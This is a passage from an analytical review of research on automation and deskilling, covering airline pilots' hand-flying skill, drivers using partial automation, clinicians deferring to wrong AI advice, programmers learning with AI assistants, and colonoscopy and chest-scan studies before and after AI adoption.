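Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month (the range was none to ten) held a steadier airspeed on the approach. After adjusting for total hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the difference between pilots in airspeed variation. Airspeed matters because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall. Pilots with more recent hand-flown approaches did not stay significantly closer to the runway's centreline or to the descent path.

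Ebbatson also looked at how many hours pilots had spent in older airliners with little automation. Pilots with more of these hours moved the controls somewhat differently but did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand. For precise flying, at least, that kind of experience seems to have helped less than a few recent landing approaches.

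Some of this may be self-selection. Pilots can often choose whether to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more. Duty rosters give a better comparison because they make some pilots land often and others rarely, regardless of preference.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used such a comparison. A European airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 pilots from its short-haul Airbus A320 fleet and its long-haul A340 fleet. Their averages were as follows.

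| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

All the pilots flew a raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. They followed the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the line of the runway and the correct descent path. Cockpit displays show the aircraft's deviation from each beam in "dots", and licensing rules allow at most one dot.

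The short-haul pilots were clearly more accurate. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and published averages for several subgroups. Combining these gives a typical deviation of 0.15 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.29 for long-haul pilots between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach. In the last stretch, with the runway in sight, the deviations were 0.42 and 0.65 dots.

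Comparing the four groups helps distinguish the effect of recent practice from that of career experience. Long-haul first officers had twice the flying hours of short-haul first officers, and more hours on their current type of aircraft, but flew less accurately. Short-haul captains had three times the hours of short-haul first officers and about as many landings, and rank made only a minor difference to accuracy. The fleet a pilot flew in was the strongest predictor of accuracy. This makes sense because most of a long-haul flight is cruising on autopilot, and only one of the pilots gets to fly the single landing.

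These results may be consistent with Casner's finding that control skills last, because the two studies measured course errors differently. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far the needle strayed. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could be half as precise as a colleague and still do well on their test.

The loss of precision was sometimes large enough to matter for a licence. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers, most of whom were probably also among the 126. Seven of the 27 captains went outside the one-dot limit at some point, against two of the 30 first officers. If the two groups were equally good, the captains would have had seven or more of the nine failures about 5 percent of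 the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence of a difference. The average deviations differed much more clearly, and the captains varied more among themselves.

Both comparisons are weakened by a difference in aircraft, since the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the same licensing limits apply to both, but nobody can fully separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice. The problem is worse for the findings on control stick use. Haslbeck and colleagues found that long-haul pilots moved the stick more and tilted it in two directions at once more often, which instructors discourage, but they accept that the aircraft may be part of the reason. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type, so his airspeed finding does not have this weakness.

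*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), an American study, found no such gap. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. On a five-point scale where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence, average grades ranged from below 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for a takeoff. The 12 pilots of large widebody aircraft did no worse than the 18 who flew smaller ones, although they landed much less often. With groups this small and a scale this coarse, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The widebody pilots also had more experience of older aircraft, which might have made up for fewer landings, though Ebbatson's results give this little support.

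Gillen's pilots also judged their own flying skills poorly. Most agreed that their basic skills had declined, yet none disagreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Their answers would have been little help to an airline trying to identify who could still fly by hand.

Seniority would not have been a much better guide to hand-flying skill. In the European sample, the long-haul captains had the longest careers and were among the less precise. Seniority did not obviously hurt performance either, since short-haul captains also had long careers and flew well. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Australian study of 287 normal short-haul flights in which pilots with few hours performed as well as experienced colleagues. Pilots' recent flying schedules would have been a better guide to the best hand-flyers in these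 samples than rank or age.

A captain and first officer on the same long-haul flight come from the same fleet, so both are likely to be short of practice if they have to take over from the automation. An airline with plenty of hands-on competence overall might still have very little on some aircraft. *Flying the Needles* suggests manual-skills training for long-haul crews, or letting pilots fly in both fleets or move between them more often.

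### Time away, surprise and volunteers

The aviation industry still relies heavily on these older tests. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for airlines in the Americas, uses the 2016 findings to argue for more hand flying, including by widebody crews. It also cites Puentes (2011), in which flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency after five minutes of practice. If skill returns that quickly, an airline might need a smaller skill reserve than Gan and Gan's model implies. But in Haslbeck and Hoermann's scenario the autopilot failed eight minutes before touchdown, so five minutes of relearning would have taken most of the time left before landing.

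A newer study, funded by the American aviation regulator, included pilots who had stopped flying altogether. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) put 24 pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight had flown recently, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control. Gathering and combining information and making estimates also seemed more vulnerable than planning or communication.

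Half of the pilots struggled to program and check a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Eleven of those who had been away took another test after five months. The study is too small to give a reliable rate of loss, and it differs from the earlier tests because these pilots had stopped flying rather than handed it over to automation. Still, it suggests that supervising automation is also a skill people can lose.

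No simulator can fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure. Ebbatson told his crews in advance that an engine and the automation would be unavailable, and gave them time to get used to the controls before the approach began. Haslbeck and colleagues came closer to real conditions in their comparison of captains and first officers by running a 45-minute scenario at night, with pilots in uniform, and disabling the autopilot partway through. This added some tiredness and surprise, but pilots in a simulator still expect trouble and know they are safe.

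Haslbeck and colleagues also had the airline schedule pilots for the test as part of their work, because they thought more skilled pilots tend to volunteer. Casner and Ebbatson both relied on volunteers, and Ebbatson's had all just passed a licence check, so their results may overstate pilots' skill. On the other hand, Casner's copilot was told not to point out mistakes, and on a real flight a colleague would probably have caught some of them.

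### Inattentive drivers and unpractised drivers

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Drivers using automation travelled further before reacting to hazards than those driving manually, whether the hazard was predictable, such as a car with its indicator on, or sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. But they rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the manual drivers rated theirs.

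Drivers don't forget how to drive in six kilometres, so their slow reactions must have come from what they were doing and attending to at the time. A driver who responds slowly when a car returns control has therefore not necessarily lost skill, and researchers cannot distinguish between these causes by measuring only reaction times after automated driving.

Road trials have followed drivers for longer. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) observed 29 people for four weeks in a Volvo that could keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this behaviour increased over the month. The third group did this often from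 the start, possibly because its members drove more on roads where the system worked well.

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, came closer to testing for lasting change. They tested 30 people who had never used such systems, having them drive on the highway both manually and with automation. The participants then used the car for six to eight weeks, mainly to commute, and repeated the test.

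At first, the drivers seemed to pay more attention with the automation on than when driving themselves. By the second test, this extra attention had declined on easy roads. The car also had to warn drivers more often as the weeks went by. Drivers did more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, so some of it may reflect growing comfort with the car.

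Strayer and colleagues measured people's attention and mental workload during manual driving before and after they used automation, but not how well they drove. A proper test of deskilling would score steering, braking and hazard detection in manual driving before and after months of automated driving, and compare the change with that of people who had kept driving manually. None of these driving studies did that. There is fairly good evidence that partial automation makes drivers less attentive, but only thin evidence that it makes them worse drivers.

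Inattention and lost skill need different remedies. Reagan and colleagues argue for systems that check whether the driver is watching the road. Such a system could reduce inattention, but it would not help an attentive driver who no longer knew how to handle a skid.

These drivers probably lose less skill than long-haul pilots. Strayer's drivers used the automation more than 70 percent of the time, which still left them a good deal of driving. They were also less likely to use it when driving was demanding, so they kept practising some of the harder parts. A long-haul pilot with two or three landings a month gets much less practice at the hardest part. The comparison could change as cars take over on more difficult roads, or for people who learn to drive in a car that does most of the steering. Strayer's participants were adults with an average age of 36, so the study provides little evidence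 about never-skilling in new drivers.

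## Experiments on whether experts catch a machine's errors

The pilots in the simulator tests had to fly without automation, whereas someone reviewing cases still has the machine's help and usually sees its answer before deciding. Gan and Gan's formula adds the reviewer's skill to the machine's evidence, so a skilled reviewer ought to catch many of the machine's mistakes, provided they keep using their own judgement after seeing its answer. Medical researchers have tested whether doctors do this, either by giving them false advice or by choosing cases that real software gets wrong.

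### Cancers the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain. The readers went through 60 examinations unaided, and six weeks later went through the same 60 with commercial software that marks and scores suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes. It had missed a cancer in 14 examinations and marked something in a woman without cancer in another 14. The researchers used pathology results or three years of follow-up to determine whether each woman had cancer.

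The median share of the 14 cancers the software missed that readers flagged fell from 71 percent (about ten) when they worked alone to 39 percent (five or six) when they used the software. The readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so they had not forgotten how to recognise them.

The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and about three quarters had at least seven. The abstract gives no results by level of experience, and ten readers would be too few for a useful comparison.

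The readers did better with the software on the 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 percent of them compared with 21 percent when reading alone. So they flagged fewer women with the software in both groups of difficult cases, and some of the missed cancers may reflect a general reluctance to flag anything in the second round. Everyone read unaided first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of the order.

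The eye-tracking data don't clearly show why readers missed more cancers with the software. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), took this as a sign of reduced search effort. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, treats reduced effort as the explanation for the missed cancers. But a 6 percent drop in fixation rate seems small beside the loss of nearly half of the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

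The readers may have used the software reasonably even though they missed more of these cancers. If software is usually right, a sensible reader gives some weight to the absence of a mark, and so will miss some of the cancers the software misses but do better on other cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which had cancer when they used AI. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) adds that they gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. A screening programme might gladly accept that trade-off. But a reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and Taib's readers did much worse on those cases with the machine than without it.

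### Accuracy by level of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

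| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, so those cases alone would hardly have distinguished the newest radiologists from the most experienced. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists and 37 among the very experienced ones, so long experience reduced the drop by about two fifths.

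The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones, so most of the apparent protection from experience comes from five people, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The gap is large compared with the variation within the groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

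Every mammogram came with advice, so we don't know how these radiologists would have scored without it. Part of the gap between the last two columns may come from correct advice raising scores rather than wrong advice lowering them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate was also high, at 12 in 40, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a system that rarely fails.

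Two other experiments also found that AI errors misled less experienced readers more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

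In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7 percent. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

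Years of experience are a crude measure of hands-on competence. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 study of AI support in which the general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the breast specialists had 11. Yet the generalists' cancer detection rose with AI to roughly the specialists' level. Among airline pilots, recent landings predicted precise flying better than career hours did. Recent unaided reading might likewise be a better predictor than seniority of who resists bad advice, but these experiments compared readers by experience or training, not by recent practice.

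### Why experience did not predict who gained from AI

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to contradict the others. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each patient had each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They made these estimates with and without an AI that gave its own probabilities. The study measured error as the distance from the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists.

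AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', but neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it either.

Yu and colleagues also showed how a study could wrongly conclude that weak readers benefit most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI. To avoid counting this improvement as a benefit of AI, the researchers measured each radiologist's unaided ability on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false relationship between unaided ability and gain.

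These results can fit with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who looked separately at cases with wrong advice, because Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted the overall effect of AI. Most of the AI's estimates in Yu and colleagues' experiment were fairly accurate. They were within 20 points of the specialists' average in 176,130 of the judgements analysed and more than 80 points away in only 371. An overall average can therefore hide a large difference in how people respond to the few serious errors.

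Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A less skilled reader gains 4 percentage points of accuracy when it is right and loses 50 when it is wrong. A more skilled reader has less to learn from good advice and resists bad advice better, gaining 2 points and losing 12. Their average gains are:

- less skilled reader: 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.3 points
- more skilled reader: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 12 = 1.3 points

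A study of average gains would find no difference between these readers, although one of them is much better at catching the machine's errors.

Some evidence suggests that experts gain less from good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after good advice. Experts may resist a machine's bad advice partly because they are in the habit of trusting themselves.

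The way the researchers introduced the AI may also matter. Yu's radiologists learned how accurate the system was, saw examples of its predictions and could earn a bonus for effort. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Yu's radiologists were better prepared to judge how much to rely on the AI, yet its serious errors still misled them. Their own errors grew by about 17 points on average when the AI was off by more than 80 points, and shrank by 0.7 points when it was within 20.

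In the study by Yu and colleagues, radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI, overall and for most individual findings. The AI did not make their hands-on skill redundant. This does not prove that they caught more of its errors, since their lead could have come from cases where the AI was right.

### Learning with AI and checking without it

The people in these experiments had already learned to read images, so the results don't show whether someone who learns with AI can later check work without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the most direct controlled test of that question. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half,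 chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group that had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

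The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that programmers without AI got more practice with errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of those errors involved ideas that the quiz tested.

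Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven participants asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65 percent, about as well as the group without AI. Four had it do all the coding and averaged 39 percent. Another four repeatedly asked it to find faults or confirm that their code was right, and they did worst, at 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more.

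More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Never-skilling is therefore a risk for experienced programmers as well as for people starting their careers. Experienced programmers are still beginners with each new tool, and may never learn it properly if AI does the early work.

The quiz measured something close to verification capacity, but it did not test automation bias, because no participant had to decide whether to overrule an AI that presented faulty code as correct. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the result also does not show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of work. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They expect AI agents, which need less human involvement, to harm learning more.

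Some of the gap could reflect differences in effort rather than learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had used it did worse on the next problems and were less persistent. They are unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in such a short time, but they may have got used to not trying.

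Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. For the main experiment, they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer that sets aside work for unaided practice could face the same problem.

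Measuring this in ordinary workplaces would be even harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn, while controlled studies measure learning on a small scale. According to the paper, the trials so far suggest that AI's effect on learning depends more on whether the person or the AI does the thinking than on the technology itself.

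### Attention, effort and responsibility

Skill cannot explain all the variation between these experiments. Pathology experts gave up correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent, while very experienced radiologists got more than half of Dratsch's misleading cases wrong. In a study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. Some of the spread arises because the experiments measured the effect differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

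People sometimes reach the right answer and still defer to a machine that is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors training as specialists, on simulated breast imaging cases with wrong AI estimates. In 19.4 percent of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. More practice at reading images would not obviously have helped them in these cases, because they had already read the images correctly and needed the confidence to act on what they saw.

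Time pressure also weakens checking. The experts in Rosbach's study relied more on the AI when they were short of time. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. A reviewer with a long queue may therefore perform worse than unhurried tests of the same person would suggest.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment (2025), 2,784 participants checked labels that an AI had suggested. They made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value than when they could reject the wrong one without replacing it. People with more favourable attitudes toward AI also made fewer corrections. Paying for good performance made little difference.

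That last result fits poorly with a common explanation of automation bias, that participants in experiments have no reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that most studies showing the bias used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, while experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. But the mammogram readers were experts doing a familiar job, and wrong advice still misled them badly. No patient's care depended on their test readings, though, and responsibility for a real patient may motivate people in a way that a small bonus does not. Dratsch suggested that making radiologists feel accountable could reduce the bias, but the 2023 experiment did not test this.

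Reviewers also need to know what it means when the machine gives no warning. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians with an AI that could withhold its advice when it was unsure. When the AI did not withhold advice, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by 9 points among those who had. When it withheld uncertain advice, the experienced users recovered all of their lost accuracy, but the others recovered only 3 points. The others still missed many more problems than when working alone, possibly because they took the lack of advice as reassurance. A clinician with strong hands-on skills may have little experience with such software.

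Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that radiologists read the image themselves before they open the AI's reading. This takes little extra effort and makes them search the whole image without help. It would also leave a record of what the radiologist saw, so a hospital could tell whether people missed tumours or noticed them and then deferred to the AI. But the resident who classified a case correctly and still followed the AI's plan could do the same after an independent reading.

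This evidence suggests that hands-on competence only partly protects people from a machine's errors. It sets the limit on what a reviewer can catch, since someone who cannot recognise a tumour cannot correct software that missed it. How much of that ability people use depends on their attention, time and willingness to overrule the machine. In an editorial published with the study by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. Clauser recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representing its own patients.

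## Clinics before and after AI was introduced

Most of the doctors in those experiments could see the software's answer when they made mistakes. Hospitals also need to know how doctors who have used the software for months perform without it. The evidence on this comes from a handful of observational studies, one in radiology and the others in colonoscopy. Most are before-and-after comparisons in working hospitals.

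### Chest scans reread after two years of AI

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who stopped using AI after about 26 months of using it to find lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that are occasionally an early cancer. Each radiologist was given the chest scans they had reported before they had the software, 980 in total across the three. They reread the scans without AI, then read them all again after three months without it.

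They had originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8 percent of the scans. The share fell to 26.5 percent in the first rereading and rose to 43.2 percent three months later. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 millimetres or less, which are usually harmless.

A changed search habit fits the numbers better than a lost ability to recognise small nodules. For two years the software had pointed out tiny nodules, so the radiologists had less reason to search each scan for them, and after some time without it they may have gone back to searching thoroughly. If they had lost the ability, they would probably have regained it slowly, and it would be odd for them to end up reporting more nodules than at the start. Habit and skill are hard to separate here, though, because three months of unaided reading is also practice, and people often relearn an old skill faster than they first learned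 it.

The study also has serious flaws. It had no reference standard, so nobody knows which scans contained nodules, and nobody can calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates or d'. The figures would be the same if radiologists' skill had not changed and they had only become less willing, then more willing, to report doubtful specks. Some of the extra nodules in the last reading may not have been real. Wu and colleagues accept that their results show changes in reporting, not in accuracy.

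The radiologists made the first readings during clinical work, when they may have left out tiny nodules that did not matter to the patient. They made the later readings for a study, so the fall from 37.8 to 26.5 percent may partly reflect the change of setting. The rise to 43.2 percent is better evidence, because it occurred between two rereadings done in the same way. But the radiologists had seen the same scans three months earlier, and no comparison group reread them without having used AI. With only three readers, one person could also account for much of the change.

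If the dip is real, it matters most when radiologists have to take over from the AI. Wu and colleagues warn of a vulnerable period when AI goes down or a hospital changes its workflow. They did not test the radiologists between the two rereadings, so any dip could have lasted anywhere from a few days to most of the three months.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy rather than radiology. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera into the bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

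*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared roughly three months before and three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the 1,443 colonoscopies they did without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent before the tool was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

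Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies performed before the AI tool was introduced with those performed afterwards. Some summaries wrongly call this a randomised trial, but nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. The centres were taking part in a separate randomised trial, in which the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, so claims of such deskilling have relied heavily on this comparison.

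Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected mainly that the two groups of patients differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues reply that having more men, and more patients under sedation, should have raised the detection rate. When they adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. This answers only part of the objection, because the groups may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room to take more patients from their waiting lists. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37 percent of patients.

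The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounding factor that they cannot rule out. However, these figures leave out screening colonoscopies, which stopped partway through the study, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

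Zhou also noted that the study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues accept this limitation and have no data to address it. If the endoscopists worked faster in the second period, they could have missed more adenomas without becoming worse at recognising them.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is roughly proportional to the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but doctors found so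 few that the data cannot rule out a drop of nearly half.

In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, which is also hard to explain. It was higher than the unaided rate at the time but lower than the 28.4 percent the doctors had achieved before they had AI, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because using it had weakened the same doctors' unaided work, which served as the comparison. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would also have fallen, with or without AI.

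Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The endoscopists still did 648 of the counted colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Osmani doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was used to detect polyps. If such a habit carried over to days without AI, detection would fall even with plenty of practice.

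van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, offer a more favourable reading. With AI watching for polyps, endoscopists might pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. This is harmless, they argue, as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and said that the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

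### After the AI is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Norway, found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

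Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Three did better afterwards and three did worse. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss is still possible.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. AI might weaken people's unaided work only while they are still using it. The three radiologists' results fit this idea, since they reported fewer nodules soon after they stopped using AI and more three months later. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish study, which found a decline, and the Norwegian one, which did not.

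Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Here, however, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the others. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

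| Study | Who worked without AI | When | Outcome | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 senior radiologists | After 26 months of use, then after 3 months without it | Scans with a reported nodule | 37.8% | 26.5%, then 43.2% |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | While using AI on other days | Colonoscopies with an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
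| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced endoscopists | After removal of AI | Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced endoscopists | After removal of AI | Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian researchers ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a change confined to the smallest growths, where the radiologists' reporting mainly changed. The Polish detection rate counted a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with several large ones.

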